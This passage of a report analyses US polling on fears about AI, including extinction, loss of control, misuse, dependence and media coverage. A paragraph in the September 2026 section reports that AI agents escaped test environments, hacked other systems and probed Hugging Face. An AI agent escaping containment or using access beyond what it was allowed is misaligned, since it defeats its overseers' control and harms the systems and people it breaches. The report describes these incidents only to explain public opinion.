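| AI taking over | 5% | 43% concerned about human extinction (YouGov, June 2025) |
| Privacy and security | 2% | 71% expected less secure personal information (February 2026) |

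The prompted results are only roughly comparable, because expecting something is different from being very concerned about it. Even so, privacy moves from last place to first, and dependence from first to third.

Much of this follows from the difference between the two question formats. When a question lists dangers, people can say they worry about all of them. When Pew asks for the main reason, they have to choose, so a worry that nearly everybody shares can come last if hardly anybody puts it first. This may be true of privacy. People have had years to get used to companies collecting their data, and may see AI as making an old problem worse rather than creating a new one.

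Where job loss ranks depends heavily on the other fears it is compared with. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. But in the open answers to Pew's 2025 survey, three times as many replies were about eroded abilities and connections as about jobs. Some respondents may not have thought of unemployment as a "risk" of AI, however likely they considered it.

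Answering an open-ended question also takes more effort than picking "somewhat concerned" from a list, and some people skip it. In Pew's surveys, 20% of those asked left the question unanswered in 2021 and 16% did so in 2025, although all of them had just told Pew that they were mostly concerned about AI or considered its risks high.

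## How has fear of losing control of AI moved?

In YouGov polls, fear that AI will end the human race fell by about ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose by almost as much by April 2026. YouGov asked the same question throughout, but it covers only extinction. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human direction and cause blackouts, but not to kill everyone, could truthfully answer "not at all concerned". There seems to be no comparably long series on milder losses of control, so the extinction question has to stand in for them.

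### YouGov's extinction series

The table adds together the people who were very concerned and those who were somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Concerned that AI will end the human race | People interviewed | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | One-day poll |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 | Survey on causes of extinction |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | One-day poll |
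| 14–18 March 2024 | 39% | 1,073 | Survey on AI |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | Survey on AI |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 37% | 1,132 | Survey on AI |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | Survey on AI |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 | Survey on AI |

The survey format changed between polls. YouGov (2023) first polled people twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. A few days later, it repeated the poll without the earlier questions about a pause and got almost the same result. In the second poll, YouGov also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and it didn't ask the 10% of people who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were.

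YouGov (2023) used a one-day poll again in November, and YouGov (2024) moved the question into a longer survey about AI. In YouGov (2026), the April wave, it was the last of 30 published questions. Respondents had already answered questions about harmful weapons, conscious machines and whether to trust military AI with deadly force, which could have darkened their mood. But the March 2025 survey also asked about 15 dangers, so the format is unlikely to account for the whole rise between March 2025 and April 2026.

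The fall in concern was too large for chance to explain. The second poll of April 2023 had a margin of error of about 3 points and the December 2024 poll had one of about 4, so the margin on the change is √(3² + 4²), or about 5 points. Concern fell by about 10 points, twice that margin. It fell only three or four points at a time, though, so no single drop was clearly larger than chance could produce.

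The December 2024 sample may have been unusually relaxed about AI. YouGov found that 28% of workers in it were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 34% the previous August and 35% the following June. The March 2025 survey is a useful check because YouGov drew a new sample and still found only 37% concerned about extinction.

The recovery in concern between March 2025 and April 2026 also exceeds the margin of error, at eight points against √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5. Averaging waves gives a steadier estimate. The two lowest readings average 36.5% and the next two average 44%, a rise of 7.5 points with a margin of about 4. Choosing where to divide the series after seeing the results makes this rise look somewhat more certain than it is, but at nearly twice the margin, it is large enough to allow for some overstatement.

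Concern in April 2026 was about the same as it had been three years earlier. The share who were very concerned followed the same path, falling from 19% in the first poll to 14% in March 2025, then rising to 18%.

The share of people who were not very or not at all concerned about extinction fell 11 points, from 49% in March 2025 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who were concerned rose eight points. "Not sure" responses rose to 18%, so some people seem to have moved from unconcerned to unsure, though totals can't show individual changes.

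### What else moved at the same time?

Fear of extinction recovered over a period in which belief in superhuman AI, if anything, slipped. In YouGov's polls, 58% thought in March 2024 that AI already was more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, compared with 60% a year later and 54% in April 2026. These figures don't support the explanation that fear rose because improvements in AI led more people to expect it to surpass human intelligence.

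The extinction figures follow people's general view of AI more closely. According to YouGov, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society fell from 42% in March 2024 to 34% that December, then rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. It was 46% in April 2026. Extinction concern fell and rose in nearly the same order, though by less. Perhaps people whose view of AI worsens become more willing to agree with any bad prediction about it, including extinction. In that case, the extinction figures measure dislike of AI as well as fear of losing control, and the totals don't show how much of each.

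Growing familiarity is a weaker explanation for the dip. The share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% to 59% between March and December 2024, while concern fell. But in April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Younger people use AI more and also worry more about extinction, so using AI may not cause the worry, but there is little sign here that it reduces it.

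The dip may also help explain why Gallup's figure fell in 2024 while Pew's hardly moved. YouGov's extinction question is entirely about the future, so worry on that question should not have dipped if people had only become happier with what AI had done so far. This makes it more likely that worry did ease for a while and that Pew's comparison of concern with excitement missed it. The evidence is only suggestive, because YouGov surveys volunteers while Pew uses a random sample.

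### "Could", "likely" and "concerned"

Other polls on losing control of AI have produced figures from 27% to 83%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. YouGov interviewed voters for AIPI in July 2023. In late October 2025, it asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely they thought various futures were. Android Central (2025) and a SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), both covered the second poll.

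The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and Jain (2026) describes the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University published its own poll on 30 September.

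| Date | Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AIPI | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe | 83% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | AI is likely to advance beyond human control | 63% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| April 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
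| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Questions about whether AI "could" cause a "catastrophe" are the easiest to agree with, because anyone who gives the event a chance above zero can say yes, and "catastrophe" covers disasters far smaller than extinction. Large majorities also agree that AI "could" cause extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey that summer, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

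Respondents asked whether extinction is "likely" must each decide how high a chance counts as likely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A person with that estimate could reasonably tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely and tell YouGov that they were very concerned.

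Whether people say they are "concerned" depends on how likely they think something is, how bad it would be and how much they think about it. Even a small chance of human extinction may be enough to concern them. Quinnipiac pairs this word with the mildest description of the threat, asking about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", whereas YouGov asks about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. It isn't surprising that Quinnipiac's total is much higher, or that 38% of its respondents were very concerned compared with YouGov's 18%.

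If everyone answered consistently, more people would agree with "could" than with "likely", and "concerned" could fall almost anywhere. These differences in wording explain most of the table, but not the gap between 53% and 27%, since both polls asked what was likely. That belief probably didn't collapse between October and June, because YouGov's own series was steady over roughly the same period. "Destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "go extinct", and may suggest a ruined civilisation with survivors. The Argument also asked registered voters rather than all adults. Neither difference seems large enough to halve a result, so the remaining explanation is that many people have no settled estimate and their answers depend on what the pollster presents to them.

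The Yahoo News poll offers some evidence for that. Android Central reported that 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of adults (61 + 63 − 100) thought both outcomes likely. Both can be true, because people can lose control of things less intelligent than they are. Still, it is odd for so many people to expect both, and a habit of choosing "somewhat likely" would easily explain it.

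YouGov's second poll of April 2023 shows how far this willingness to agree can go. In it, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That share was 66% when YouGov named nuclear weapons as the cause, but only 46% when it named AI. People should not be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction in general, but a vivid example evidently makes the danger easier to imagine.

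Poll questions that name AI find about as much concern about human extinction as questions that mention only "a technology". In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. The April figure for AI was four points higher, which is within the 4.8-point margin of error for that comparison. Respondents may well have had AI in mind both times.

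A condition in a survey question can also change what the answer means. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity *if developed without proper safeguards*. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree, so the result does not mean that half of Americans expect the harm to happen, though it does show how many think AI needs restraint.

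In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% chose none of these answers, so counting everyone outside the 22% as seeing at least a moderate risk would inflate that group from 63% to 78%. The 37% who picked "almost certain" or "significant" are probably the closest match for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity, well below the two-thirds in the headlines.

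A habit of agreeing with alarming statements matters less for trends, because it raises every wave of a repeated question.

### Did warnings and incidents raise the fear?

Expert warnings in 2023 led to no lasting rise in concern about extinction in YouGov's polling, the one series able to show it. YouGov found 46% concerned in April, before the news about Hinton and the extinction statement in May, and 43% in November. The November poll came three days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, when AI was again in the headlines. The warnings may have caused a spike over the summer that YouGov did not catch.

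September 2026 was a stronger test than the 2023 statement, which was a single sentence from people who mostly carried on as before. According to SmarterArticles, the main events began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Hubinger's estimate followed the next day. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed.

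News about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, came at about the same time. On 16 September The Express Tribune reported that "rogue" OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. The headline was written as if readers had already heard of the hack. By December both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Unlike forecasts of extinction, which people have to take on trust from experts, these reports gave the public evidence of small losses of control that had already happened.

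Several polls followed within three weeks. SmarterArticles treats them as the public's reaction, writing that "the belief rose on cue" after noting Politico's 63%, but its earlier figures came from the Yahoo News poll, which had a different pollster, question and set of answers. The change of wording alone might explain the difference between the 53% who thought destruction likely and the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Compared with The Argument's June poll, which was closer in time, the same September result would be a 36-point rise.

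CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This wording is closer to the ordinary meaning of losing control than any extinction question, because it describes AI acting on its own and includes harm short of extinction. The question would be a good one to repeat. The result is limited evidence of a shift in September, since most Americans might have given the same answer in August.

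From 18 to 21 September, *The Economist* and YouGov asked people how serious AI's risks are, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A rise in concern is consistent with an effect of the warnings, but respondents could have taken "risks" to mean job losses or fraud as easily as AI escaping human control.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from that month, compares new polling with 2023 and finds concern up from 42% to 61% among liberals and almost unchanged among conservatives. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so if moderates' views had not changed, the 19-point rise would lift the national figure about five points from its 2023 level, to somewhere near 50%. That is a few points above April's 45%, but the estimate is rough and a gap of that size could be chance.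 The comparison also doesn't show when liberals became more worried. It could have happened over the summer, before anyone had resigned, or during the recovery of 2025.

The clearest comparison across September comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question in March and September 2026, though it was about harm in daily life rather than loss of control. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac called little changed. So people did not become gloomier about what AI would do to them personally during six months that included the resignation, the warnings and the reports about agents. They may still have become more afraid of extinction, since a person can think AI might one day kill everybody and still find it useful day to day.

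Even a clear jump in fear would have been hard to attribute to one cause. The resignation, Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face report all came within nine days, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which combines news about warnings with news about rogue agents. Separating their effects would have required a panel survey with waves in August and late September.

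In the Politico poll, about half of adults thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. But 45% were already concerned in YouGov's April survey, five months before Coxon resigned, and people who already considered the danger real had little reason to change their answer when an expert agreed with them.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, argued in June that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very quickly. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is no longer a theoretical danger, but few people would have noticed any difference at home. If Jain is right, Quinnipiac's flat result is about what we should expect after such an incident, and we can infer little from it about how people would react to one that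 emptied their bank accounts or shut down their hospital.

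## How have fears of misuse and dependence moved?

In YouGov's polls, fears of misuse and dependence grew by similar amounts between March 2025 and April 2026, so the results don't suggest that people were switching from one to the other. The increase in worry about misuse mostly returned it to its 2023 level. Worries about human oversight and mental health grew faster, but neither fits clearly into a single category of fear.

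### YouGov's 15 dangers

YouGov asks people how concerned they are about each of 15 possible dangers from AI. It published results for the whole list in March 2025 and April 2026, but its articles about the August 2023 and June 2025 polls give figures for only eight and four of the dangers, respectively. The table shows the share of people who were very concerned.

| Possible result of AI | Group | Aug 2023 | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Apr 2026 |
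|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | Misuse | 60% | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Political propaganda | Misuse | 55% | 52% | – | 56% |
| More powerful surveillance states | Misuse | 50% | 46% | – | 52% |
| Harmful weapons | Misuse | – | 42% | – | 44% |
| Criminal activities | Misuse | – | 40% | – | 39% |
| Less human creativity and drive | Dependence | – | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| More dependency on technology | Dependence | – | 45% | 50% | 49% |
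| Less face-to-face contact | Dependence | – | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | Neither | – | 47% | – | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | Neither | 54% | 53% | – | 54% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | Neither | 53% | 48% | – | 53% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | Neither | – | 43% | – | 46% |
| Worse mental health problems | Neither | 37% | 33% | – | 43% |
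| Stronger social biases | Neither | 37% | 35% | – | 37% |
| Replacement of human jobs | Job loss | 50% | 48% | – | 45% |

Deepfakes, propaganda, surveillance states, weapons and crime count as misuse because somebody has to make them or carry them out. Declines in creativity, independence and face-to-face contact count as dependence because they can happen without anyone meaning harm. The wording of the "neither" items leaves the cause open. A chatbot might manipulate someone on its own, or because an advertiser designed it to. Mental health might suffer because a teenager confides only in a chatbot, or because her classmates share fake nude pictures of her.

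From March 2025 to April 2026, the average share of respondents who were very concerned rose by about three points for the misuse items and five for the dependence items. The weapons and crime items account for the whole difference between the two groups. Concern about deepfakes, propaganda and surveillance rose by four to six points, the same range as for the three dependence items.

Concern became more intense but hardly more widespread. The average share of people who were very or somewhat concerned across all 15 items was 75.7% in March 2025 and 75.5% in April 2026. For deepfakes, this combined share fell from 85% to 81%, while the share who were very concerned rose. Part of the rise in "very concerned" answers may come from the survey's design, since YouGov showed each person only 10 of the dangers in 2026, and people may choose the strongest answer more freely when rating a shorter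 list. For extinction, however, the combined share rose by eight points, perhaps because it started at only 37% and had far more room to grow.

### One change of mood?

If a general change of mood explains these movements, worry about particular dangers should rise when people's overall view of AI worsens and stay level when that view is steady. In YouGov's polls, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose seven points between March and June 2025, then levelled off. Worry about each of the four dangers with June figures also rose five points by June, then moved by no more than one point.

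That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because YouGov's June article was about increases. The four items it covers were chosen because they rose, so they would appear to rise together, and the article gives no figures for the other 11 dangers.

The complete lists from March 2025 and April 2026 are a fairer test. Thirteen of the 15 items rose and two fell, with an average rise of four points. The margin of error on the change in one item is about √(4² + 4.7²), or 6 points. If every worry had really grown by four points, chance alone would therefore put roughly two-thirds of the measured changes within three points of the average. Eleven of the 15 were that close. The exceptions were human oversight and mental health, which each rose 10 points, crime, which fell one point, and job loss, which fell three.

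Chance could explain some of these exceptions, but probably not all. Many respondents rated several items, so the changes should be more alike than they would be in 15 separate samples. Increases of 10 points are also just large enough to stand out after allowing for the number of comparisons.

Human oversight rose from sixth place to second. Concern about extinction rose over the same period, which would fit a growing fear of losing control, but the wording of the oversight item also fits a fear of dependence.

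A darker public mood explains the trend in worry about job loss least well. On YouGov's list, the share very concerned about the replacement of human jobs slipped from 48% to 45%, even though people became more pessimistic about jobs in their answers to other questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Some people may have got used to the idea of AI replacing jobs, or the three-point fall could be chance.

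The 2023 figures support a change of mood, but suggest that much of it was a return to earlier levels. YouGov published eight results from that August, and all eight were lower in March 2025, by three points on average. By April 2026, six were within three points of their August 2023 levels. The exceptions were again mental health, six points higher than in 2023, and job loss, five points lower.

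None of the dependence items has a published figure for 2023, so it is unclear whether they were recovering or reaching new highs. YouGov's 2023 list of dangers that at least half of people were very concerned about included neither human oversight nor any of the dependence items. If that list was complete, the 57% for oversight in 2026 was a new high, while the dependence items, at 47% to 50%, may have changed little.

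Other surveys show a similar dip and recovery. Fear of extinction fell and rose again over roughly the same years, and Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Gallup recruits its panel at random, so the pattern is unlikely to be a result of YouGov's reliance on volunteers. However, Pew's measure of concern against excitement hardly dipped.

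A panel survey suggests that the mood was also steady for at least part of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,241 people from a randomly recruited panel in both February–March and June–July. In its full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to just under 40%, a change well within the margin of error. The survey was able to detect change, since it found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points over the same months.

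These worries may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general in early 2026, 83% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. The closest items on the AI list that April were at 81% and 75%. People who dislike what phones and social media have done to privacy may answer similarly about any technology a pollster names.

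### Are people more afraid of AI or of its users?

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more, a choice that YouGov's list doesn't require. Of those surveyed, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

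That result is compatible with the 73% in the same poll who were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Even if the other 27% all chose human misuse, at least 25% of adults (52 − 27) were concerned about that threat but more concerned about what people would do with AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about rogue agents. The poll shows that more people chose misuse as the greater worry, but it doesn't measure how much more it worried them. Someone terrified of both dangers but slightly more afraid of misuse counts the same as someone who doesn't think rogue agents are a real danger.

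The question also tests the two fears narrowly. "Harm to humanity" suggests something on the scale of a war or an engineered disease, so a person who mainly worries about a scammer imitating her grandson might not find her concern in either option. Quinnipiac offered no option about dependence. In Pew's open-ended answers from June 2025, the order reverses, with more people naming human control of AI than misuse, perhaps partly because Pew counted some kinds of misuse separately.

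A majority in the poll chose people, rather than AI itself, as the greater danger. A single poll cannot show whether that month's reports of rogue agents had persuaded anyone to choose AI.

### What people expect AI to do to human abilities

In June 2025, Pew measured fear of dependence more directly by asking whether AI will make people better or worse at particular things. The survey's overall margin of error was 1.6 points.

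| Ability | AI will worsen it | AI will improve it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 37 points |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 9 points |

Kennedy and colleagues also report that 16% expected no effect on creative thinking and 25% expected none on relationships. For each of the three abilities, between 16% and 20% were unsure.

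General dislike of AI cannot explain why the differences vary so much between abilities. It would produce similar answers about every ability, but far more of Pew's respondents saw some benefit for problem-solving than for relationships. General dislike can affect all the answers, but people can still have particular reasons for fearing one kind of dependence more than another.

Unfamiliarity is not a good explanation either. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people, but 61% of them expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% expected it to harm relationships, compared with about four in ten people aged 65 and over in each case.

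Two other surveys also found that pessimists outnumber optimists. In a July 2025 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), Americans expected AI's effects on many human capacities over the next decade to be powerful and mostly negative. Elon University reports that the public was considerably more negative than several hundred experts who had answered the same questions earlier.

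In summer 2026, Annenberg found that 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on education and skill development and 29% expected a positive one, close to Pew's result for problem-solving a year before. That spring, 43% had expected a negative impact on the creative arts and 22% a positive one. The two organizations' questions are worded too differently to show a trend. Pew could easily repeat its three questions, which would show whether fear of dependence is still growing.

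### Did deepfakes raise fear of misuse?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A few days later, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. These were two of the most prominent deepfakes of the election year, and their dates are clear enough to check whether public worry about misuse changed afterwards.

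Axios (2023) reported in September 2023 that half of Americans expected misinformation spread by AI to affect who won the 2024 election, and that a third would trust the result less because of AI. Because these worries existed before January 2024, a later survey would show a change only if compared with an earlier one.

In mid-March 2024, less than two months after AI-generated robocalls imitated Biden's voice, YouGov asked whether AI had been good or bad for each of ten sectors. Politics came out worst, with 50% seeing a negative effect and 14% a positive one, followed by the media, at 45% negative. This is the best-timed poll for judging the effect of the calls, but without one from before them, there is no way to tell whether they contributed to these views.

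Later that year, Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* reported that a majority of Americans were highly concerned that people would use AI to create fake information about the candidates. The survey measured how common this fear was during the campaign, but not whether any particular fake had increased it.

YouGov polled people before and after the 2024 election, in August 2023 and March 2025. Between the two polls, the share very concerned about deepfakes went from 60% to 58%, and the share very concerned about propaganda went from 55% to 52%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and neither suggests a lasting rise. Concern could have risen in 2024 and fallen after the election, in which no deepfake clearly changed the result, but polls this far apart would not show that.

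A later scandal, over the chatbot Grok, comes closer to testing whether misuse raises public concern. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and posted them on X. In YouGov polls, 63% of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes in both June 2025 and April 2026, about three months after the scandal. If the scandal raised concern, the effect had either faded by April or was too small to detect.

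But the question is badly suited to this kind of harm, because it is about "misleading video and audio deep fakes". The Grok images were still pictures, and a fake nude can humiliate the person in it even when everybody knows it is fake. No survey here included the same question about AI-made sexual images before and after either the Swift or the Grok incident, so whether either incident changed that fear is unknown.

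Deepfakes may worry people so consistently, even without new scandals, because people doubt that they can recognise them. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (March 2024), only 28% thought they could always or usually tell a video of a real person from one made by AI. Pew found in June 2025 that 53% had little or no confidence that they could detect AI-made content, though 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to.

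### Did lawsuits and studies raise fear of dependence?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI. More families sued that autumn. The lawsuits describe young people's reliance on chatbots but also accuse the companies of unsafe design, which is another reason to keep mental health separate from the dependence items.

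The share of respondents who were very concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems fell from 37% in August 2023 to 33% in March 2025, five months after Garcia sued. It then rose to 43% by April 2026. YouGov's June 2025 article does not list mental health among the worries that had grown. If YouGov asked about it that month, most of the 10-point rise probably came later, which would match the timing of the Raine case and the lawsuits that followed.

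Concern about mental health rose six points more than the average item in YouGov's list, which is the list's best sign that events raised a particular worry. The sign is not conclusive, because news reports in the same months also described chatbots encouraging users' delusions, and concern about human oversight rose just as much without a comparable series of lawsuits. Polls in July and September 2025 could have shown whether concern jumped after the Raine case, but YouGov's published figures skip from June 2025 to April 2026.

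Worry was high in Annenberg's 2026 surveys, taken after the lawsuits, but there is no earlier reading to compare them with. In June and July, 61% expected AI to have a negative impact on children's safety online over the next ten years, and 11% expected a positive one. In the spring, the figures for mental health and well-being were 48% and 17%. Children's safety online also covers sexual images and predators, so the June and July result doesn't show how many people had chatbots in mind.

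In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), an August survey from before the lawsuits, 25% said it was never morally acceptable to use AI to simulate human conversation when lonely, while 50% said it was always or sometimes acceptable. By comparison, 59% said it was never acceptable to use AI to impersonate someone's voice or appearance. People evidently condemned misuse much more readily than a use that might lead to dependence. Repeating the question about loneliness would be especially useful because it could show whether the deaths changed that.

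Research on thinking skills also made news in 2025. In February, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University reported that office workers and other professionals who had more confidence in AI said they did less critical thinking when using it. On 10 June, a team led by the MIT Media Lab released a study in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group's brain activity showed the weakest connections between regions, and many in the group struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

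The MIT study drew wide news coverage from about 17 June, after Pew had finished its interviews, so it cannot explain why half of Pew's respondents expected AI to damage creative thinking. The February research came early enough to have influenced them, but Pew had no earlier result for comparison.

YouGov's next poll, from 27 to 30 June, was much better timed to pick up any effect of the coverage of the MIT study. Concern about lost creativity and about dependency on technology had each risen five points since March, as one might expect if the coverage had alarmed people. However, concern about deepfakes and about face-to-face contact had also risen five points, and the study, an experiment on essay writing, gave people no reason to worry more about either. The rises could also have happened at any time since early March, and the study came out more than three months after that.

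## Does news coverage change which dangers people fear?

In experiments, people who read about a danger of AI become slightly more afraid of it, and their other fears do not reliably shrink. It is much harder to tell whether years of news coverage have changed which dangers the public fears. The dangers that got the most news coverage up to late 2024 were not the ones Americans most often named in their own words in 2025.

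According to the theory of agenda-setting, heavy coverage of an issue makes people consider it more important, whatever they think should be done about it. The idea goes back to 1972, when Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that the issues undecided voters in one American town thought most important closely matched the issues in the news. Such a match has at least three possible explanations. The news may have shaped the voters' priorities, editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, or editors and voters may both have reacted to the same events. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites studies and polls in which public attitudes to new technology "mirror the news media's stance", but the same three explanations could apply.

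Researchers measure coverage by content analysis, which means counting themes or tone in a large set of news texts by fixed rules.

### Three decades of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record. It covers more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016, which contained over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or concerns from a fixed list. A hope or concern counted if at least one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs didn't express the concern, but that requiring two marks would have missed about 40% of those that did.

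The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, though there were only 231 such mentions in thirty years. Worry about jobs also became more common, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. The study's list of concerns included military uses but not fraud, fakes or over-reliance, so it can't show whether fear of losing control grew faster than fear of misuse or dependence.

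General opinion of AI barely changed over roughly the same period, judging by a 1987 Cambridge Reports poll and a 2015 Monmouth poll. Both asked the same question about harm and good, which doesn't measure fear of losing control, so that fear may still have grown.

Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Worry about loss of control became more common there too, which they take as some evidence that the newspaper reflects wider attitudes. But Reddit users often discuss news articles, so the coverage could also have shaped their posts.

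### Coverage after ChatGPT's launch

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, and used software to label every sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became up to three times as common relative to other labels.

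Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to fraud and other misuse of AI, and to threats too vague to classify. The vague threats roughly doubled, to around 30% of the sentences, which means that many of the later warnings gave readers no particular danger to fear.

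The amount of coverage changed far more than its tone. The sites' average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. Multiplying these averages by the share of articles with danger-related language gives a rise from about 50 such articles a month to 377. If that share had not changed, there would still have been 317 a month after the launch. The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be smaller.

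In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) found a similar surge in ten European and American newspapers, from 273 headlines about AI in the six months before the launch to 1,409 in the six months after. They scored each headline on an "AI anxiety" index that combines nine features of its wording, including whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether the verb describes a human action, and whether the headline mentions dangers such as machines escaping control or replacing people. The index rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones.

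Much of the regional rise probably came from a change in which newspapers were writing about AI. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish daily, had the lowest score of all ten newspapers. Before the launch, it published 79 of the regional group's roughly 100 headlines (a total estimated from the study's growth figures). Afterwards, it published only about a third of the group's headlines. If the group score is an average across headlines, this shift would have raised it even if no newspaper had changed its style. Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss the change in score for four regional newspapers, whose increases ranged from 16% to 59%, all below the group's increase.

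The index also measures how unsettling a headline sounds, not which danger it describes. A headline about whether AI will write your wedding speech scores points for being phrased as a question and for making AI the subject. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones after the launch, although the negative share grew.

### Which dangers get the most coverage?

Two overlapping studies by one team classify news articles by the dangers they describe. Both use English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o summarising and categorising the harms in each article.

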